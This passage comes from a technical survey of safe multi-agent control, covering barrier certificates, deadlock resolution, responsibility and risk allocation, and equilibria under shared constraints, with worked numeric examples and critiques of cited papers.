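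Urs Borrmann and colleagues applied equal shares to barrier functions for robot swarms in 2015. Each robot has one condition for every neighbour. Many times a second, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the one its task requires. For robots moving in a plane, each condition restricts only motion along the line between two robots, so they can still slide past each other. *The Robotarium* (2016), which describes a robot laboratory that outside researchers use remotely, reports that these "safety barrier certificates" correct users' commands more than 30 times a second. Ten small robots swapped positions with the certificates running.

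Equal shares work badly when one robot brakes better than the other. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, first tighten the definition of safety so that it allows for braking distance:

$$\text{closing speed}\ \le\ \sqrt{2\,(a_1+a_2)\,(g-D)}$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the strongest accelerations that the robots can produce. With limits of 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 2 metres, the robots may close at 2.83 metres per second. At exactly that speed, they must brake at a combined 2 metres per second squared. An equal split would require 1 from each, which the weaker robot cannot deliver. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the condition in proportion to the acceleration limits, so that the robots brake at 0.5 and 1.5, the most that each can do. When there is room to spare, the same rule gives the agile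 robot more freedom to speed up.

Wang and colleagues proved that the swarm stays safe as long as every robot satisfies its part of each condition. Robots that do not know their neighbours' limits estimate them from local measurements. They demonstrated the method on one large, slow robot and three smaller ones.

### Robots that stop and stay stopped

Suppose each of the two robots on the line has its goal behind the other robot. They approach, slow down and stop 1 metre apart, each blocking the other. Grover and colleagues proved that this deadlock always occurs under equal shares when both robots and both goals lie on one line, however strongly each controller steers towards its goal. Unequal shares would not help, because once the margin is zero, the allowed closing speed is zero, and so is any share of it. One robot would have to step aside or back up, which a rule that only limits approach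 does not require.

Grover and colleagues define deadlock as a state in which the safety layer commands zero velocity before the robot has reached its goal. It arises at the edge of the safe set, where the pull towards the goals and the push of the safety conditions cancel out. In one of their laboratory runs, three robots got stuck until a person intervened. A small random nudge can free the robots, but they may get stuck again. Grover and colleagues designed a decentralised procedure that provably leads robots out of deadlock and demonstrated it with two and three robots.

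Where paths cross, as at a doorway, a difference in speed can be enough to decide which robot goes first. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) detects a possible deadlock from the angle between the robots' relative position and their relative velocity. An angle near zero means the situation is almost symmetric. The slightly faster robot then speeds up just enough to clear the crossing before the other arrives. Suppose both are 2 metres from a doorway, the first moves at 1 metre per second and the second at 0.9, and each robot is half a metre long. The second needs 2.22 seconds to reach the doorway. The first has to travel 2.5 metres in that time, so it must speed up by 12.5%. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) uses a similar test for robots in cluttered surroundings. Other systems break the symmetry by convention, such as having every robot pass on the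 right. Aircraft systems break it by telling one plane to climb and the other to descend.

### Shares that depend on risk

Braking limits are fixed, but a robot's surroundings change. Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2023), in *Risk-aware Safe Control for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via Dynamic Responsibility Allocation*, recalculate the shares at every step. For each pair of robots, they measure how close the current motion comes to breaking the barrier condition, allowing for bad luck in how the robots move. Adding up a robot's pairwise risks gives its total risk $R_i$. Robot $i$ may then use this share of the freedom it has in common with robot $j$:

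$$\omega_i=\frac{R_j}{R_i+R_j}$$

Lyu and colleagues call this a responsibility share, but a larger share means more freedom to approach, not more of the burden. Suppose robot 1, in the middle of a crowd, has a total risk of 3, and robot 2, at the edge, has a risk of 1. If they may close at 2 metres per second, robot 1 has to be more careful and may contribute only 0.5 metres per second, while robot 2 may contribute 1.5.

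Two robots alone always get equal shares under this rule, because the risk between them is the same from either side, so only third parties can make the shares differ. The formula also adds a constant to every pairwise risk to keep the totals positive, and a large constant makes the shares more equal. Adding 10 to both totals in the example would raise robot 1's share from 25% to 46%.

The two shares add up to one, so if both robots meet their shares, the original condition holds. Lyu and colleagues use this to prove safety at a chosen confidence level. They assume that every robot applies the rule, can observe all robots' positions and velocities, and knows the distribution of random errors in motion. They also assume that each robot's optimisation problem has a solution.

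In 50 simulated trials with three cars merging on a ramp, every pair stayed more than the required 5 metres apart. In a second test, six robots swapped places, using a right-hand rule to avoid deadlock. They finished in 402 seconds, compared with 617 for a central controller. The central controller minimised the total correction at each moment rather than the time to finish, so equal shares are a fairer comparison. Compared with equal shares, the gain was only 4.7%. The gain came from the two robots in the middle, which stopped and let the others circle around them instead of trying to break out.

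### One robot takes the whole task

If robots share every correction, each one reacts to every neighbour. In *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025), one robot of each pair usually makes the whole correction. Each robot calculates how much it would have to change its planned acceleration to satisfy the safety condition alone, and bids the square of that change. The lower bidder takes responsibility. For example, if the robots need changes of 0.4 and 1 metres per second squared, they bid 0.16 and 1, and the first takes responsibility. A robot that would exceed its acceleration limit bids infinity. If both robots bid infinity, both enforce the condition until one can satisfy it within its limit again. There is also a maximum number of pairs that each robot can be responsible for.

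Three robots that are all close to one another can then take one pair each instead of two. But the responsible robot still has to guess what the other will do. When the robots can communicate, Autenrieb and Spiller assume that the other accelerates away equally hard, which fits two robots that both react. If the robots keep this assumption after the auction, the responsible one makes half of the necessary correction and the other, which is not required to react, may make none. The simulations do not show how much this matters, since they cover runs with 3, 8 and 20 robots in a square 6 metres wide without collision counts or a competing method.

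Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation*, assign responsibility for each pair centrally and prove that the group stays free of collisions. The proof assumes that each robot's estimate of the other's acceleration is at least as unfavourable as the truth, which rules out the optimistic guess above. It also assumes that every robot can satisfy all the conditions assigned to it within its acceleration limits.

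A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here each variable is 1 if a given robot is responsible for a given pair and 0 otherwise. The full problem is too slow to solve in real time, so Autenrieb and colleagues simplify it by adding up separate costs for each pair, calculated like the bids in the auction. The simplified program has no condition linking one pair to another, so its best solution gives each pair to the robot with the lower cost, as an auction without a maximum number of tasks would.

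In a simulation with 100 robots, the last robot reached its goal after 7.50 seconds, compared with 22.60 seconds when every robot enforced all its conditions. The robots also took smoother paths and made smaller corrections. However, the simulation left out the acceleration limits, so it did not test the assumption the theorem depends on most.

### Shares inferred from human drivers

Robots that share roads with people cannot use an auction to decide who gives way. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, infer from recorded behaviour how people divide the effort of keeping apart. Their model assumes that each driver has a preferred action and that the group makes the smallest weighted change to these actions that satisfies the barrier condition. Each driver's change has its own weight, and a driver with a high weight gives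 way less.

On the line, both robots have a preferred speed of 1.5 metres per second, and together they must slow down by a total of 1. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the optimal solution slows the first robot by 0.25 and the second by 0.75, so they move at 1.25 and 0.75. This method divides the correction between the robots, not the allowed speed. If one robot has parked, the other can therefore keep its preferred speed, because no correction is needed. However, the calculation requires knowing both robots' preferred speeds.

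A program adjusts the weights until the model's actions match the recorded ones. Remy and colleagues applied this method to pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. When a faster car came from behind, the model learned that the slower car usually gave way. When both cars started side by side at the same speed, which driver gave way varied from pair to pair. The model averaged these cases and assigned both drivers equal responsibility in every position.

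Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, predict a range of possible allocations of responsibility and the probability of each. They used five minutes of drone footage from one real intersection. For a car that arrived after another, the model at first predicted two likely outcomes, speeding up or slowing down. As the car came closer, the prediction shifted towards the car giving way.

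Nobody can observe the true allocation, so the test was how well the model predicted the cars' paths one second ahead. A miss is a prediction that is wrong by more than 1 metre at some point:

| Prediction method | Average error | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers follow their preferred action | 0.41 m | 49% |
| Five versions of the responsibility model | 0.18–0.22 m | 9–10% |
| Network that predicts actions directly | 0.14 m | 1.3% |

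The responsibility model explains much of how drivers adapt to one another, but a network that doesn't model responsibility predicts far better. Most cars in the footage moved at constant speed, and two of the five versions learned to give everyone the same weight in every situation. In both the 2024 and 2026 studies, the researchers also had to specify the drivers' preferred actions by hand, and a wrong guess would distort the inferred shares of responsibility.

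Neither model guarantees safety, because both allow predicted actions to violate the barrier condition with a penalty. They allow this because it is hard to find a barrier function whose condition the cars can always satisfy within their control limits. The weights also describe how drivers behave, which may differ from how a designer wants a robot to behave or from what counts as fault under traffic law. For example, a robot trained to expect slower cars to give way would learn to push in from behind.

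### Learned policies with barrier functions

A barrier function can also correct the actions of a trained policy, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. In *HMARL-CBF*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) train policies on two levels. The upper level chooses a skill for each car, such as changing lanes. The lower level carries out the skill by solving an optimisation problem with barrier conditions at every step. A neural network tunes the problem's settings, including how cautiously the car approaches others.

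They tested the method on simulated traffic with 15 to 40 vehicles. A car succeeded if it reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road:

| Setting | Success with barrier functions | Best of four methods without them |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 99% | 48% |
| Intersection | 97% | 73% |
| Roundabout | 99% | 85% |
| Bottleneck | 99% | 75% |
| Tollgate | 99% | 11% |

Larger penalties did not eliminate the difference. When Ahmad and colleagues made the safety penalties ten times larger for the best method without barrier functions, its result in the bottleneck fell from 75% to 66%.

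The barrier conditions were necessary but not enough. When an ordinary controller replaced them, no car succeeded in four of the five scenarios. With barrier conditions but fixed settings at the lower level, success was 52% in merging and zero elsewhere. Random skill choice lowered success to between 65% and 94%. The safety theorem requires the conditions to hold at the start and at every step, but it does not prove that the lower level can always find an action that satisfies them.

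Another approach is to train a network to imitate the barrier calculation, so that robots need not solve an optimisation problem while they move. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, first train a team with MAPPO, which ignores safety costs, and then freeze its policy. A graph neural network learns to add corrections to the policy's actions. The paper, an extended abstract at the AAMAS conference, announces "zero-violation" safety, but its own results show a violation rate of 3.3%:

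| Method | Violation rate | Arrival rate |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO with learned barrier corrections | 3.3% | 82.9% |
| MACPO | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| MAPPO | 31.2% | 84.8% |

The method is therefore about as safe as MACPO and gets more agents to their targets. This result is useful, but it does not guarantee safety, because the barrier condition is only a penalty in the network's training and nothing enforces it afterwards. The abstract defines the violation rate as one minus the arrival rate, which would give 17% rather than 3.3%, so it is unclear what the figures count. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that frequent corrections can cause deadlocks in narrow passages.

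### When the conditions conflict

If robots could change their velocity instantly, standing still would satisfy all their pairwise conditions, provided that every pair was already a safe distance apart. Robots with momentum cannot stop instantly. Suppose three robots on a line can each brake or accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. The middle one is at rest, and the other two approach it from opposite sides at 2.83 metres per second, each with 2 metres to spare. Both pairs satisfy Wang and colleagues' limit, which assumes that both robots in a pair brake. But the middle robot cannot move away from both of the others at once, and each outer robot needs 4 metres to stop by itself, so at least one pair will come too close.

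No division of responsibility can help here, because no joint action is safe. A central shield would have used its backward calculation to keep the robots out of this situation. Pairwise conditions skip that calculation, which makes them fast enough for large groups. In two dimensions, the middle robot might escape sideways, unless other robots block it there too.

In milder cases, the division of responsibility decides whether a solution exists. Suppose each pair needs an extra separating acceleration of 0.8. If both outer robots brake at 0.8, the middle one can stay where it is. If the middle robot is responsible for both pairs, it has to accelerate by at least 0.8 to the left and to the right at the same time, which is impossible. A cost calculated separately for each pair does not account for this conflict. If the outer robots plan to speed up and the middle one plans to stay put, the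 middle robot needs the smaller change for each pair, so it is made responsible for both. The 2025 auction can limit each robot to one pair, which would prevent this. The simplified 2026 program has no such limit, and its theorem assumes that the problem never arises.

When a robot's conditions conflict, its optimisation problem has no solution and the safety layer returns no command. Lyu and colleagues suggest adjusting the rate constant together with the action, or adding a condition that keeps the problem solvable. Autenrieb and Spiller chose their constants by simulating many encounters between two robots, and they acknowledge that this only approximates a crowd. Remy and colleagues' models always return an answer because they allow violations.

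A designer can also leave more room from the start by not assuming that the other robot will brake. In the example with three robots, each outer robot must then be able to stop within its own 2 metres. This limits its speed to 2 metres per second instead of 2.83 and keeps all three robots safe.

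## What happens when agents with their own goals share one limit?

Most of the robots in the previous section followed rules that one designer had written for all of them. Agents with different owners each pursue their own reward, so a designer has to ask where they will settle. The usual answer is a generalised Nash equilibrium, a permitted joint choice from which no agent gains by an allowed change of its own action:

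$$x^*\in C\quad\text{and}\quad u_i(x_i,x^*_{-i})\le u_i(x^*)\ \text{ for every agent } i \text{ and every } x_i \text{ with } (x_i,x^*_{-i})\in C$$

Here $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff, $x^*_{-i}$ is what the others do, and $C$ is the set of joint choices that satisfy the constraints. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, unlike in an ordinary one, each agent's options depend on how much of the limit the others leave unused.

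### Two users and one unit of capacity

Suppose two users share one unit of network capacity. They take amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$, which they value at $2\log x_1$ and $\log x_2$, so both always want more. If user 1 takes 0.9, user 2's best choice is to take the remaining 0.1, and then neither can gain by changing their own amount within the limit. Every other split of the whole unit that gives both users something is also an equilibrium. All these equilibria satisfy the limit, but the limit does not determine the split, so a user who arrives first can take nearly everything without breaking a rule.

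The equilibria differ in the users' Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much each user would gain, per unit, from a small increase in capacity. These are $2/x_1$ and $1/x_2$, or about 2.2 and 10 when the split is 0.9 and 0.1. *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) introduced the normalised equilibrium, which fixes the ratio of the multipliers in advance. If the multipliers must be equal, then $2/x_1=1/x_2$, so user 1 gets 2/3 and user 2 gets 1/3. If user 1's multiplier must be twice user 2's, each gets 1/2.

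The multipliers work like prices. If both users paid 3 per unit, user 1 would buy 2/3 and user 2 would buy 1/3, which together equal the available capacity. If user 1 paid 4 per unit and user 2 paid 2, each would buy 1/2.

Under suitable concavity conditions, each ratio of the agents' multipliers leads to exactly one equilibrium, but someone still has to choose the ratio. In *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026), Cao, Fu and colleagues choose it to raise the agents' total reward. Other researchers look only for variational equilibria, in which all agents' multipliers are equal, because generalised Nash equilibria are hard to find in general. Even this can be slow, because with nonlinear shared constraints, moving a joint action back into the permitted set may require solving a separate optimisation problem at every step (*A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium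 Seeking*, 2026).

### Learning in turns

Agents that don't know one another's payoffs have to learn their way to an equilibrium. Alatur and colleagues, whose two-agent game showed that a shared penalty can fail, studied this in constrained Markov potential games. These games have a potential function $\Phi$, a single function of the joint policy. When agent $i$ alone changes its policy, so that the joint policy goes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's own expected reward $V_i$:

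$$\Phi(\pi')-\Phi(\pi)=V_i(\pi')-V_i(\pi)$$

If all agents have the same reward, the potential function $\Phi$ is that reward. Some games where agents have separate goals, such as traffic congestion, also have a potential function. In the capacity example, $\Phi = 2\log x_1+\log x_2$.

The joint policy with the highest potential $\Phi$ within the constraints is always an equilibrium. However, the agents usually do not know $\Phi$, and searching for this policy becomes intractable as the number of agents grows.

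Without a coupled constraint, agents in such games can all improve their own rewards at the same time and still reach an equilibrium. When they share a limit, simultaneous updates can break it. Suppose the limit is 1 and the two users hold 0.4 each. Either user can safely take the remaining 0.2 if the other doesn't change their share, but if both take it, the total is 1.2.

In Alatur and colleagues' method, the agents therefore take turns. They start from a safe joint policy. In each round, each agent works out its best safe policy with the others' policies held fixed, which is a single-agent constrained problem. Only the agent with the largest gain then switches, and the process stops when no agent can gain more than a small tolerance. If both users start at 0.4, user 1 would gain more than user 2, so it takes the unused 0.2 and they stop at 0.6 and 0.4. If both start at 0.1, they stop at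 0.9 and 0.1. Both results are equilibria, but the split depends on the starting point.

The process must end because every switch raises the potential. With $n$ agents, $H$ steps per episode, rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, it takes at most $2nH/\epsilon$ rounds. For example, ten agents with 20 steps and a tolerance of 0.1 need at most 4,000 rounds. But a safe starting policy can be hard to find, and if an update exceeds the limit even slightly, the agents may get stuck at an unsafe policy.

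Alatur and colleagues tested the method in two small simulations. In one, two agents crossed a 4×4 grid to the same target and were allowed an average of at most 0.1 collisions per run. They learned to collide in about one run in ten, the most the limit allowed. The other simulation had eight agents with separate rewards, each of which preferred the most crowded action. Crowding had a cost of 1 if the run began in an unsafe state, which happened half the time, and the limit on the average cost was 0.5. By this description, no policy could have exceeded the limit, so the simulation was a weak test of safety.

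### Learning at the same time

Competing firms may be unwilling to take turns updating their policies. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) lets all agents update at once. Each agent sees the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the shared cost. The agents aim for a slightly stricter budget than the real one and keep each new policy close to the current one. Each agent updates its policy to improve its own reward while the estimated cost is within the stricter budget, and to reduce the cost when the estimate is above it.

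The convergence proof assumes that the agents start safely with some margin and can always regain a minimum margin without moving far. They must also all run the same algorithm, which Jordan and colleagues acknowledge may count as implicit coordination. At the end of each stage, the agents keep one of their recent policies at random, and the proof requires them all to pick the same one, so agents that never communicate would still need a shared random draw.

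Agents also learn more slowly when they learn independently. Under the proven bounds, halving the tolerance can multiply the experience needed by 128, compared with 32 for the turn-based method with safe exploration. Jordan and colleagues simulated up to eight factories choosing between clean and dirty production, and a market of small electricity sellers. The factories approximately met a minimum production requirement, and the sellers, on average, stayed within a cap on total supply.

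Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, note that the 2024 method can break the limit while the agents are still learning. Their own method prevents this in games that the agents play in a single step. It adds a barrier to each agent's payoff:

$$u_i(x)+\eta\,\log\big(d-c(x)\big)$$

The second term falls without limit as the shared cost $c(x)$ approaches the budget $d$, and $\eta$ sets its strength. All agents adjust their choices at once, in steps small enough to leave at least half of the remaining margin. In the capacity example with $\eta=0.1$, the users would settle at about 0.645 and 0.323 and leave 0.032 unused. Because the barrier penalizes both users' capacity use at the same rate, they end near the equal-multiplier split wherever they start.

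This guarantee requires a safe starting point and exact information about how each agent's choice affects its payoff and the constraints. In a simulation with five users sending traffic through a network, the flows stayed within the capacity of both restricted links at every step.

Jordan and Kamgarpour also proved that equilibria exist under weaker conditions than earlier proofs required. Rosen's proof requires the average of any two safe joint choices to be safe. This fails in the 0/1 example from the first section, where the agents choose 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$ and the constraint is $pq\le 0.1$. The pairs (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) are safe, but their average, (0.55, 0.55), gives $pq\approx 0.3$, which exceeds the limit. Gérard Debreu's older proof, from 1952, requires each agent to have a permitted choice whatever the others do. This fails in the capacity example if user 1 takes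 more than the whole unit.

The new theorem requires the constraints and payoffs to be concave only in each agent's own choice, with the other agents' choices held fixed. The constraint $pq\le 0.1$ meets this condition because $pq$ is linear in $p$ when $q$ is fixed. At the edge of the safe set, each agent must also be able to move away from every limit they have reached. In the 0/1 example, either agent can do this by choosing 1 less often.

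### Opponents with a common budget

A shared limit can also link agents with directly opposed interests. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studies two players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player moves through its own states, and only the rewards and a joint budget link the two players. Neither player knows in advance how its actions change its state.

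The rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, but the costs must come from a fixed distribution. If the costs could also change arbitrarily, no algorithm could guarantee that both the losses from imperfect play and the overspending would grow more slowly than the number of episodes. With a fixed distribution, Ding and colleagues prove that both grow no faster than the square root of that number. Going from 100 episodes to 10,000 therefore raises the bound on total overspending tenfold and cuts the bound on average overspending per episode to a tenth.

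This guarantee suits a budget better than a collision limit, because underspending in one episode can offset overspending in another. The method adjusts a shared penalty weight according to what both opponents have spent, so they need a common record of their spending.

### Equilibria for teams of neural networks

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) introduced MADAC (multi-agent dual actor-critic), which trains neural networks to keep to a limit at every step. Its agents share one reward, so their goals do not conflict. Each agent learns two policies. The safety policy ignores reward and keeps the team as safe as possible. The task policy earns reward, but it may choose only actions that leave the team able to stay safe by switching to the safety policies.

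The agents update one at a time, in a random order. Ten agents with five actions each then compare 50 options in each state instead of almost ten million joint actions. For small games with exact calculations, Li and Azizan proved that an agent always has an allowed action when it updates, that the known safe region never shrinks, and that the task policies reach a generalised Nash equilibrium. The region may still leave out some safe states, because enlarging it can require several agents to change their policies together.

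The neural-network version loses the strict guarantee. Li and Azizan tested it on three simulated robots. They divided each robot's joints among two to four agents in two ways. The limits covered posture, speed and, for an ant-like robot, distance from walls. Over five training runs per task, MADAC generally earned more reward with fewer violations than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. On the simplest robot, MAPPO-Lagrangian ended up about as safe as MADAC, which heavily violated the speed limit early in training.

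These tests measured reward and violations, but not whether an agent could still gain by changing its own policy, so they do not show that the networks reached an equilibrium.

### Who enforces the limit?

In an equilibrium of this kind, an agent that deviates either breaks the constraint or gains nothing, as Ding and colleagues note. An agent willing to break the constraint may therefore gain a lot. For example, when the users have 2/3 and 1/3 of the capacity, user 2 could take 0.6 instead. Its payoff would rise by 0.59 if it faced no consequences, while total use would reach 1.27 times the capacity.

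The learning methods above do not deal with such an agent. Suppose one of Jordan and colleagues' electricity sellers keeps following its own reward when the total exceeds the cap. The others still see the excess and cut back, so the cap may hold, but they make all the cuts and the seller that ignored the rule profits.

A penalty can remove the motive if it is large enough. Suppose each user pays a fixed rate for every unit by which the total exceeds the capacity. The equilibria of the new game, in which the users are free to break the limit, depend on the rate:

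| Penalty per unit of excess | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2 | users take 1 and 0.5, so the total is 1.5 |
| 3 | users take 2/3 and 1/3 |
| 4 | users share the whole unit, with user 1 taking between 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 10 | users share the whole unit, with user 1 taking between 0.2 and 0.9 |

The penalty must be at least as high as each user's multiplier. A rate of 3 is just enough for the equal-multiplier split, but a split of 0.9 and 0.1 needs a rate of 10, because the user with little capacity has the strongest motive to take more. A higher penalty protects the limit but also allows more unequal splits. If an inspector catches only a quarter of violations, the penalty must be four times as high to have the same average effect.

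The right penalty rate depends on payoffs that the enforcer may not know. *Distributed GNEP Algorithms without Multiplier Sharing and Applications to Multi-Robot Coordination* (2026) describes an earlier method that computes equilibria by solving the game repeatedly with a rising penalty on the shared constraint. This works as a calculation, but an enforcer who raised real penalties this way would have to tolerate violations until the rate was high enough. Flam and Ruszczynski (2008), in *Finding Normalized Equilibrium in Convex-Concave Games*, also note that agents must coordinate repeatedly on the way to an equilibrium because coupled constraints must be enforced.

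A central shield could make excess use impossible by controlling the supply. But if the users request more than one unit in total, the shield needs a rule for whose request to cut. If it reduces both requests in proportion, a user that asks for 9 units while the other asks for 1 receives 0.9 units, so both have a reason to exaggerate.

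## How should a shared budget of cost or risk be divided?

A designer can remove the motive to exaggerate requests by dividing the limit before agents make them, but then needs another basis for the division. *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021) surveys the options for agents that affect one another only through a shared resource. The resource may be a budget that runs out, such as money or fuel, or a capacity that renews at every moment, such as the power a cable can carry.

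### Quotas, prices and reallocation

Suppose 100 heaters share a cable that can supply 60 of them at once. At any moment, each heater needs to run with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Fixed quotas can guarantee the limit by giving only 60 heaters permission to run. On average, 30 of those heaters don't need to run, while 20 of the other 40 do but aren't allowed to. The heaters do not communicate once they have their quotas, but the planner has to assign capacity before anyone knows which heaters will need it. Finding the best quotas under a hard limit can also take time that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

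A looser quota limits each agent's average use. All 100 heaters can then run whenever they need to, because they draw 50 units on average, but the total exceeds 60 about 1.8% of the time. A linear program finds the best quotas of this kind quickly. A designer who wants to cap the chance of an overload can use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to stray from its average. In this example it guarantees that overloads occur at most 9% of the time, well above the actual rate, so relying on it often means holding back more capacity than necessary. De Nijs and colleagues describe a method that relaxes the bound according to measured violation rates, but the relaxed bound is no longer a strict guarantee.

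Prices let a coordinator find average-use quotas without planning for every agent itself. The coordinator announces a price per unit. Each agent makes the plan that would be best if it had to pay that price, then reports how much reward the plan would earn and how much of the resource it would use. The coordinator calculates the best mix of all the plans reported so far, which also yields new prices, and repeats these steps until the prices stop changing. With 60 units for the heaters, the price is zero because average demand is 50. With 40 units, the price would rise until the heaters with the least urgent needs waited.

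Reallocating the budget during operation can use information that quotas and prices cannot. In one method, an arbiter acts like a central shield. If the agents' intended actions would together exceed the limit, it chooses the permitted combination with the highest expected future reward. All the heaters would then run when they needed to, except in the 1.8% of moments when the arbiter had to delay a few. The agents also learn how often the arbiter overrides them and plan accordingly. For budgets that are used up over time, each agent can calculate in advance how valuable every possible amount would be to it, and a coordinator can use these values to redivide the remainder at each step.

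| Method | Communication before acting | Communication while acting | Limit it can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas | planner sends each agent its quota | none | hard or average |
| Prices | prices go out and planned use comes back, repeatedly | none | usually average |
| Reallocation | none, or enough to agree on initial plans | states or requests go out and decisions come back | hard or average |

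Reallocating the budget requires a working connection and enough time between actions to compute a new division. *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (De Nijs and Stuckey, 2020) proposes replanning only when the risk of breaking the shared limit becomes too high. The paper reports that this takes less computation and earns more reward than naive replanning while still respecting the limit.

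### Ten agents and a 1% risk

A designer can treat risk as a resource too. Suppose ten agents may together have at most a 1% chance of any failure. Because the sum of separate risks is never smaller than the fleet's risk (Boole's inequality), the limit holds if the individual risks add up to at most 1%, which allows 0.1% each. The largest equal share that would really be safe depends on how the failures are related:

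| Relation between failures | Largest equal share |
|---|---|
| At most one agent can fail in a run | 0.1% |
| Failures are independent | 0.1005% |
| All agents fail together or not at all | 1% |

The middle figure solves $1-(1-p)^{10}=0.01$. Knowing that failures are independent therefore allows almost no extra risk per agent at this level of risk. A common cause, such as a storm that would destroy either the whole fleet or none of it, allows ten times as much. But if a designer assumes a common cause and the failures are actually independent, ten risks of 1% would put the fleet's risk at almost ten times its limit.

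The sum also permits unequal shares, like those of the search-and-rescue team in which one robot had to enter a hazardous zone.

### Moving risk to where it helps most

Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams developed risk allocation in 2008 for a single vehicle. In their example, a racing driver wants to finish quickly while keeping the chance of hitting a wall below a set limit. Driving close to the wall saves more time at a corner than on a straight, so the best plan takes most of its risk at the corner. Their algorithm, iterative risk allocation, alternates between finding the best path for the current division of risk and moving risk from places where the path doesn't use its full allowance to places where the allowance limits the path.

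Ono and Williams (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, extended the idea to several agents by creating a market. Each agent $i$ has a cost $J_i(\Delta_i)$, such as travel time, that falls as its permitted risk $\Delta_i$ rises. At a price $p$ per unit of risk, it demands the amount that minimises

$$J_i(\Delta_i)+p\,\Delta_i$$

An auctioneer raises the price if total demand exceeds the fleet's risk budget and lowers it if some of the budget is left over.

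For example, two drones share a risk budget of 1%. With a risk of $\Delta$ percent, drone 1 needs $9/\Delta$ minutes for its mission and drone 2 needs $1/\Delta$ minutes.

| Price in minutes per percentage point | Drone 1 demands | Drone 2 demands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1% | 0.33% | 1.33%, so the price rises |
| 25 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.8%, so the price falls |
| 16 | 0.75% | 0.25% | 1%, so the price stays |

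At a price of 16, the missions take 12 and 4 minutes, for a total of 16 minutes. With equal shares, they would take 18 and 2 minutes, for a total of 20. The market finds the lowest total cost as long as each extra bit of risk brings an agent less benefit than the one before. Ono and Williams proved that this holds for their model, in which the vehicles' motion is linear, the costs and constraints are convex, and the random disturbances follow a bell curve.

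In a simulation, a market divided a total risk limit of 0.1% between two unmanned aircraft fighting a forest fire. Both do their jobs better at low altitude, but the cost function penalizes flying high 100 times as heavily for the water tanker as for the reconnaissance aircraft. The market gave the tanker 99.2% of the risk budget, and the tanker used nearly all of its share directly above the fire. The total cost was within 0.01% of a central planner's.

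The market was also faster than the central planner. In *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, Ono and Williams (2009) report that with eight agents the market took 38 seconds and central planning took 319, not counting communication delays. The market's speed depended on the rule for changing the price. When the auctioneer changed the price in proportion to excess demand, as in textbook economics, the market took 798 seconds. In each round, every agent has to wait for the slowest one to work out its demand.

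### When an agent understates its risk

The agents in this market share only their demands, so nobody else can check how dangerous their plans are. Suppose each of the ten agents from the earlier example reports a risk of 0.1%, but one of them really runs a risk of 2%. The reported total is exactly 1%, but if failures are independent, the true chance of at least one failure is 2.9%. Even if the other nine took no risk at all, the dishonest agent alone would exceed the limit.

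That agent completes its missions faster and pays for only a twentieth of the risk it takes. It has a 36% chance of completing 50 missions without a failure, so the excess risk may not show in its record for a long time. An honest agent with a poor model of its surroundings does the same damage. The scheme therefore needs an independent estimate of each agent's risk, based on its actual plan rather than its demand.

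Misreporting demand is less dangerous. Ono and Williams assume that agents treat the price as fixed, but in a small market each agent can influence it. If drone 1 has its own owner who actually pays for risk, that owner can claim to want only 0.6%. The price then falls to 6.25, at which drone 2 demands the other 0.4%. Drone 1 needs 15 minutes instead of 12, but its owner's payment falls from 12 to 3.75. Total mission time rises from 16 to 17.5 minutes, while the fleet's risk stays at 1%. If nobody collected the payments, an owner who cares only about speed would demand as much risk as possible.

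### Learning each agent's share of the penalty

In a market, each agent pays the same price per unit of its own use or risk. When a team learns under a penalty, its agents often receive the same total cost signal instead, and an equal penalty ignores how much reward each would lose by adapting. LiRA (Lagrangian responsibility allocation), the method by Cao and colleagues for choosing the ratio of the agents' multipliers, trains agent $i$ on this reward:

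$$r_i-N\lambda\rho_i\,c,\qquad \rho_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i=1$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, $c$ is the shared cost, $N$ is the number of agents and $\rho_i$ is the agent's responsibility share. The common multiplier $\lambda$ still responds to the total cost. With three agents and $\lambda=2$, equal shares give each agent a penalty of 2 per unit of cost, while shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give penalties of 3, 1.8 and 1.2. If there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier and set of shares.

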